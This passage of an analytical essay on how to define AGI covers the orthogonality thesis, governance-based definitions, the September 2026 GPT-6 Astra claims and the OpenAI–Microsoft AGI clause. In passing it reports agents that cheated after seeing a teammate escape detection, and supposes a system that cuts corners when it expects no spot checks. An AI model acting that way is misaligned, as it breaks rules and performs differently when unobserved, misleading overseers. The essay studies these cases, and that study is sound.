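| Progress in connecting symbols to things won't carry over to causal reasoning | A correlation above 0.7 between the two across at least ten leading model families within a year |
| Cultural and institutional abilities will vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates with cultural abilities as strongly as institutional abilities do |
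| No single advance will bring proportional gains in physical tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models | One model gains on both, by amounts within a factor of two, without training for specific tasks |
| Training that takes account of agents' incentives will improve coordination | An ordinarily trained model does as well, with no significant difference in at least five evaluations |
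| Single innovations that claim to meet several preconditions won't bring gains on several | One innovation brings significant gains on three preconditions at two or more levels |

Few theories of AGI have such exact criteria for what would prove them wrong, but some of the tests are weak. Five evaluations could easily miss a real advantage, so the fourth prediction might fail its test even if it were true. The first might fail only because the best-funded developers make models that are better at everything. Bakshi warns that models' shared training data can also produce misleading correlations.

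The predictions are also about how abilities vary together, and do not address whether a system outside all institutions would be less intelligent. Bakshi proposes measuring institutional intelligence by how well several agents coordinate, which is a test of capability.

Later results have weakened his main example. He points out that models that did well on the original ARC puzzles scored about 20 per cent or less on the second set, and he expects the same to happen with each harder test. It did happen when ARC-AGI-3 came out, but about six months later GPT-6 Astra was finishing the games more efficiently than the human baseline.

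### Normative intelligence as the highest threshold

An article on Mondaq, by a chief executive who also researches AI, divides AGI into four thresholds and presents each as harder than the one before. *Cognitive* intelligence is the ability to reason and combine knowledge, which the article describes as achieved. *Functional* intelligence is the ability to get results in the world, where AI still has far to go, according to the article. *Phenomenological* intelligence is inner experience, which the article describes AI as only mimicking. *Normative* intelligence is the ability to behave socially, culturally and morally, which the article calls "not even on the agenda".

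The four are worth separating because a claim that AGI has arrived might refer to any of them, but they aren't successive stages. A guide dog learns many rules and follows them reliably, although it can't do algebra. A machine might follow every norm of an office without any inner experience.

The verdict on normative intelligence is also too sweeping. The category combines morality with relationships, appreciating beauty and searching for meaning, and the article describes no test for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score when it had the rule is modest evidence that AI already has part of what the category covers.

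### Intelligence and final goals

The main argument against making good values a requirement is the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues roughly that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any *final goal*, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a machine could be brilliant at physics, engineering and persuasion, and use all of these skills to count sand.

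Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns what is possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal.

The orthogonality thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call instrumental intelligence. They argue that the idea of AI escaping human control requires a different notion, general intelligence, so it can't be combined with the thesis in the same argument. Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, makes a similar point about the definition of AGI. On his account, a system that can improve its plans but can't assess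 whether its goals are worth pursuing lacks *normative generality*, and so isn't general.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from wanting to change it. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world and know exactly why people find its goal worthless. It would still have no reason to change the goal, because doing so would probably mean fewer paperclips.

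This answers Müller and Cannon's worry and keeps part of Geudens's proposal. A general system should be able to tell whether a goal is incoherent or rests on a false belief, because thinking about goals is a cognitive task. An examiner could check this by asking the system about a goal, but requiring it to act on its conclusion would be a demand about its values.

Sound judgement likewise combines an ability, foresight, with concern for the people affected. In the Greek legend, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. A machine that granted his wish without foreseeing the problem would lack an ability, while one that foresaw it and granted the wish anyway, knowing what Midas would have wanted, would lack concern for him. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the judgement that decides whether a goal is worth pursuing, and treats it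 as separate from intelligence. That seems right for concern but not for foresight, which is part of planning well.

Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation not to do it. Even if they are right, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it doesn't follow that the superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung points out that these philosophers accept that there are *amoralists*, people who can discuss ethics expertly but don't care about it, and deny only that an amoralist's statements express genuine moral judgements. A machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone would be an amoralist in this sense, and would be no less clever.

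### Whether language models are an exception

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add a word like "wrong". If it is asked to design a paperclip factory, its design won't use people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step.

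Heylighen adds that values are necessary for intelligence because of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of deciding which facts matter without checking them all. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and every way of dealing with each. People avoid this because they have many different values, built up by evolution and experience, that rule out most options before they come to mind.

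This is a good argument that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore what is irrelevant, but a sense of relevance need not be moral. A burglar planning a break-in can also ignore irrelevant facts.

Heylighen's claim about training also has counterexamples. In Vaid's experiments, most agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, while agents running Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Both models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so such training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule.

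Even if language models usually had good values, that would not make good values part of the definition of intelligence. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that intelligence without good values is possible from the claim that such AI is likely. Heylighen's argument is mostly about the second claim. A definition has to cover unlikely cases too, and it would be odd to define general intelligence in a way that excluded an ingenious villain, human or artificial.

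### Governed AGI

A few writers include oversight in their definition of AGI. *The Constellation Thesis* (2025) proposes "Governed Artificial General Intelligence", which it describes as general intelligence achieved through governance instead of autonomy. It argues that a system wise enough for people to trust it with general intelligence would also be wise enough to accept that it should not act alone.

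In the proposed system, a human coordinates six AI systems. The paper reports scores of 99.4 per cent on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 50 per cent on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It says both scores exceed any individual model's published results. For the Olympiad, this can be true only if "individual model" means one of the six, since models from OpenAI and Google had each scored 83 per cent that July.

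Programming and mathematics are also a narrow basis for a claim of general intelligence. The paper's summary mentions no comparison with the same six systems working without the human. The human might have contributed skill as well as oversight, or six attempts might have been better than one. A fair experiment would keep six attempts and replace the human with someone who knew the procedure but no mathematics.

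Even a successful experiment would show only that governance can improve performance, as Chang's coordination layer and Törnberg's institutional rules might too. A capability test would measure that improvement even if the definition didn't mention oversight.

### Two identical systems

To consider governance separately from capability, suppose a laboratory has a system that can do nearly any intellectual task. Staff record its actions, a safety board approves its goals, and an engineer can switch it off. A thief copies the system, its tools and its memory, and runs the copy on equally powerful computers without supervision. Both systems answer every question identically and do equally well on every project. The laboratory's supervisors watch but never need to intervene.

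If legitimate governance is part of general intelligence, the laboratory's system may be generally intelligent, but the stolen copy is not, although it can do all the same things. If a court later licensed the thief and appointed a supervisor, the copy would become generally intelligent without changing in any way. The laboratory's system would stop being generally intelligent if the safety board's legal authority expired.

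We describe something as intelligent mainly to explain and predict what it can do, and the theft makes no difference to that. A defender of governance could reply that some properties depend on outside circumstances. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if no instrument can detect the difference. But a banknote represents an authority's promise, so its origin matters to what it is in a way that a system's origin does not matter to its intelligence.

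Another reply is that real supervisors intervene, and if they correct mistakes, the laboratory will get better results than the thief. In that case, the more capable unit is the system together with its supervisors, a difference that a capability criterion already covers. This doesn't show that the model inside the laboratory is more intelligent than its copy.

The requirement would also create gaps in regulation. Suppose a law said that anyone operating an AGI must report it, secure it and pay for inspections. If a system had to be under legitimate governance to count as AGI, the law would apply to the laboratory but not to the thief, even though the thief's system is more dangerous. A company could also escape the law by dismissing its safety board.

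Legislators could fix this by extending the law to any system as capable as an AGI. But capability alone would then determine which systems the law covers, and the part of the definition about governance would be redundant. Such a law should define the systems it covers by what they can do, and then require governance.

### Fitness for a role

Someone who values governance can accept all this and still argue that governance helps determine whether a system is fit for a role. A judge must understand the law well, but she must also be impartial, give reasons, and be subject to appeal. The stolen copy could write the same judgment as the laboratory's system, but nobody would have a duty to obey it. An unsupervised system might likewise be unfit to run a hospital, however much medicine it knew.

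Governance can also make performance more trustworthy. Suppose a system handles 990 out of 1,000 insurance claims correctly when it expects spot checks, but only 900 when it doesn't, because it cuts corners. It can get 990 right in both cases. An insurer deciding whether to use it needs both figures, because a single test under supervision would overstate how well it works without supervision.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this practical view, recommending ways for AI agents to establish reputations, make contracts and settle disputes because these would encourage cooperation and limit the damage when agents break legal or social norms. These recommendations do not require a new definition of intelligence. Pirani, Tomazzoli and Spalazzi (2026) are more explicit about shifting the focus, writing that the central issue is "no longer intelligence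 itself" but preserving trust, human sovereignty and the integrity of the whole system.

The claim that a system needs governance to be fit for use is much easier to defend than the claim that it needs governance to be intelligent. But anyone who makes only the first claim concedes that an ungoverned system can be generally intelligent. Governance is then a condition for using such a system, or a cause of its good behaviour. Supporters of a capability criterion have to accept that the label "AGI" isn't enough for a hospital to decide whether to use a system. Hospitals already check a surgeon's skill and licence separately, because a surgeon can have one without the other.

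## Who decides, and whether one definition is needed

A hospital can check how skilled a system is and how it is supervised without calling it an AGI, but companies have made valuable rights depend on whether a system counts as one. Somebody then has to decide, and the people who know most about a system usually have a stake in the decision.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one. He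 also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote "AGI has arrived", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Huang promised 400,000 more. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

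Huang's interest in selling chips is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian magazine Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding a few would rule out AGI only if the definition allowed no failures.

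Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more serious objection. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. She concluded that nobody has a stable enough definition to say that Astra is an AGI. That leaves the claim unproved, though it could still be true.

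### Astra against the proposed tests

No test of AGI is generally accepted, so the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests proposed over the decades. One was the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. For this test and Turing's game, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. It had direct results for Astra in other areas, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities in the proposed tests.

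The list includes ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet. They counted success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so a system that did all the others would still be one short of eight. Forrester objects that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems right, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten.

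The table applies the main criteria to GPT-6 Astra. Later models have their own column because their results can't show what Astra could do in September.

| Criterion | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict on Astra | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | None, but GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Untested, probably a pass | Untested |
| The standard for people (Chen and colleagues) | More capable than the models they judged intelligent | Yes | Yes, by the same reasoning |
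| Ten domains (*A Definition of AGI*) | None; GPT-5 scored 57% | Untested | Untested |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Met 65% of requirements in Epoch AI's tests, below its standard for employees | No, on a small sample | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short |
| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate it | None possible | None possible |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Strong evidence in small games; AGI not shown | GPT-6.2 scored 100% |
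| Most non-physical work, including projects lasting months (METR) | Epoch's tests, on much shorter work | Not shown | Not shown |
| Learning unwritten rules (NormGym) | None; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% | Untested | Untested |
| Patchwork AGI | Concerns groups of agents | Doesn't apply to one model | Doesn't apply to one model |
| Legitimate governance | Depends on who runs it | No single verdict | No single verdict |

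Only the standard for people clearly supports Brockman and Huang, and it would have supported them before Astra existed. OpenAI's own charter doesn't support them on present evidence.

The most important gap in the table is probably long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero. In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman called the choice between storing memories inside the model and writing them on a scratchpad a detail. Like any workaround, a scratchpad satisfies a capability criterion if it works, but someone would have to test Astra over weeks to find out whether it does.

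### A framework for judging definitions

If definitions lead to such different conclusions, one response is to assess the definitions themselves. Aguilera Briones designed DAF-AGI, a framework with five criteria for assessing how well a definition could settle a public dispute.

- *Operationalisability*: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- *Generality*: it requires breadth across fields fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system had not prepared for.
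- *Explicitness on autonomy*: it states whether a system must set its own goals.
- *Reference standard*: it says exactly whom or what to compare the system with.
- *Procedural stability*: results from different years remain comparable, and nobody can change the rule after seeing a result.

A definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on each. Aguilera Briones gave these marks to a leading example of each type.

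| Type of definition | Operationalisable | General | Explicit on autonomy | Reference standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
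| Learning efficiency (ARC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The marks are not added up, because a total would hide what people disagree about. A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, sets no threshold, so it gets a low mark for operationalisability and is not marked on the other criteria.

The second half of the framework is an audit of power, which records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit isn't scored either, since people with an interest in a definition may still write a good one. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and can revise it internally without disclosing how. A non-profit produces the ARC tests and publishes its rules, but the people who design the tests also control their revision.

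The framework helps to explain why only the first type of definition in the table, which has the worst marks, supported the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match a well-educated adult across all ten domains. But anyone making the claim can choose the tasks, so a system could qualify by outperforming the adult at translation, trivia and coding, even if it remembered nothing from the day before.

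Under the definition based on learning efficiency, the claim failed because the best entry in a 2025 competition had scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the harder ARC-AGI-3 remove that reason for rejecting the claim.

A larger weakness is that the marks, like the verdicts, come from one person. Aguilera Briones grouped the definitions in another way and found the same conflict between them, but conceded that this was not an independent test. Nobody has shown that other people would give the same marks. Learning efficiency, for example, gets "high" for operationalisability because the ARC tests exist, but a second scorer could reasonably have put "partial" because nobody can calculate the formula that Chollet gives as his definition.

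The framework also can't be used to choose between the last two definitions in the table, because their marks are identical. Those definitions might well classify Astra differently if it learns games quickly but can't retain what it learned. Aguilera Briones would accept this, since the framework is meant to expose such a choice and show who is making it.

### Values inside the definitions

Aguilera Briones expects the dispute to continue even with better evidence, because AGI resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an *essentially contested concept*. Calling something "art" or "democracy", for example, praises it as well as describing it. Two critics can agree on every fact about a pile of bricks in a gallery and still disagree about whether it is art. Gallie also required the rival sides to accept a common example of the concept. The human mind might be that example for AGI,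 but Aguilera Briones leaves this open.

This fits some disputes about AGI better than others. Whether Astra could do most of the paid work of 2025 at a professional standard is a factual question that enough testing would answer. Testing can't determine whether a system that did so without lasting memory would deserve to be called generally intelligent.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make the related argument that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Defining it requires deciding which behaviour is desirable, a decision they think many definitions of AGI present as technical. For example, Mustafa Suleyman's proposed successor to the Turing test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and so treats making money as the mark of a capable mind.

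Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' most telling example is the exclusion of physical work, as in "Levels of AGI". Yet a test of physical work can be specific. In one proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The researchers regard the preference for mental tasks as a value judgement that can also influence which machines people build. They think definitions can't avoid values, and they want people to state those values openly and the public to have a say in choosing them.

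The values in a definition of AGI affect which tasks count and how much, but a system's performance on those tasks is still a fact, so a verdict isn't only a matter of opinion. Similarly, a driving test reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but whether a learner stopped at the red light is a fact. As with the weights in universal intelligence, the choice of values matters most when a system's abilities are uneven.

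### The clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the terms through the companies' statements and press reports. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Aguilera Briones, public accounts indicate that OpenAI, which stood to regain the rights, would itself decide when it had achieved AGI.

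In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year had tied AGI to profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to measure than the charter's, but it has little to do with intelligence. Google's search engine has earned far more than $100 billion, and nobody considers it an AGI.

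In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and would also have rights to models and products through 2032, including those OpenAI made after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the panel would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

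OpenAI and Microsoft changed the deal again two months later. Under the terms in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't state whether the panel still has a role or why the companies made the change.

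Brockman's announcement therefore had no known effect on the partnership. A formal declaration in March 2026 would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake. By September, the partnership's terms depended on dates and a cap on payments rather than on whether AGI existed.

Investors may not care much about the word either. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the market was indifferent to Huang's claim. This counts a little against Aguilera Briones's view that whoever decides when AGI has arrived can move company valuations, though a post on X is weak evidence of how investors would react to a legally binding verdict.

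Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vagueness about AGI sustains investment and attention, because nobody can check a promise with no clear content and no date. A company that promises AGI can revise what it meant, so its failure is harder to see than that of a company that promises a diabetes drug. This is plausible, but the paper analyses public statements and doesn't measure how much investment depended on the vagueness. Investors may have expected useful products, whether or not they were called AGI.

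### A new name with the old definition

A government can also change a term without changing what the law covers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

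This definition is broad enough to cover a program that recommends films. In official American usage, such a program may now be called "Super Intelligence", while Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for systems that outperform tens of thousands of experts. The order needn't change anyone's legal duties, because those depend on the definition. But someone who reads that an agency has bought "Super Intelligence" could wrongly assume it has a machine smarter than its staff.

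### Agreeing on one definition

The simplest approach would be for everyone to adopt the same definition of AGI. Fortune (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties as an attempt to decide more scientifically whether a model has general intelligence. A common standard would make different companies' announcements comparable, and small countries could use it without paying to write their own.

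The main difficulty is deciding who writes the standard. Aguilera Briones points out that most countries are "definition-takers", which regulate AI by thresholds that others wrote and can revise. The 19 Latin American countries in one index produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI, so they have little influence over the companies and committees that set standards. Aguilera Briones argues that a country should be able to examine an imported definition, challenge it and refuse later changes. Aguilera Briones calls this ability *definitional sovereignty*, and doesn't want every country to invent its own definition. A shared standard could meet this demand if countries could take part in revising it.

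Another difficulty is that people want verdicts for different purposes. Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the standard, and a $1 million inspection would prevent $1 billion of damage if it did. The expected benefit of inspecting is $100 million, so a regulator should treat the system as an AGI and inspect it. But a court deciding whether a partner had lost its contractual rights would normally want a probability above 50 per cent.

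The regulator and the court could use the same definition and require different levels of proof, so that example alone doesn't call for two definitions. The argument for separate definitions is that different users of a definition also care about different properties. A regulator may want to know whether a system can break into a power station, while a business partner may want to know whether it can earn money, and no single score would be a good guide to both.

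### Keeping several definitions

People could instead keep several definitions and say each time which one they mean. Someone might report that Astra is an AGI by the standard for people, has not met the charter's definition and has no score in the ten domains. This is accurate, and the listener learns much more from it than from "AGI has arrived".

The qualifications can get lost. A company could show that its model meets an easy definition, and a newspaper could then report the consequences of a hard one, such as the end of most office jobs. Brockman creates the same problem, without deceiving anyone, when he invites users to decide for themselves. Each listener supplies a different definition, so people who all say that AGI is here may believe different things about what Astra can do.

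### Dropping the term

A third proposal is to stop using AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which shares two authors with *Unsocial Intelligence*, argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement and encourages bad science, because researchers can't properly test progress towards something they haven't defined. It recommends that they pursue many different, specific goals and involve more people in choosing them.

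Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast that Information Age quotes, though he added that it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the description but suspected that the term mattered to OpenAI's fundraising.

Specific thresholds already guide many practical decisions about AI. OpenAI's safety rules have a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could do this without deciding whether Astra was an AGI. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold and applied it to its own model, so even a specific threshold still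 needs an outside check.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has replied to such proposals that a term can be meaningful even if it becomes ambiguous as we get close to what it describes. A driver in Scotland can head for London, and other people will know which way she is going. Once she reaches the suburbs, people can reasonably disagree about whether she has arrived, because "London" could mean the area inside the motorway ring, the area within the city limits or Trafalgar Square.

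Irving's reply is convincing about the past. In 2002 the term "artificial general intelligence" distinguished people who wanted a machine that could do many things from people who were building chess programs, and it didn't need an exact threshold. The term still separates Astra from Deep Blue. But now that AI is closer to AGI, anyone writing a contract, a law or a safety rule needs a more precise definition. They can specify the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the help it is allowed and who judges the result, and keep "AGI" for conversations in which a rough meaning is enough.
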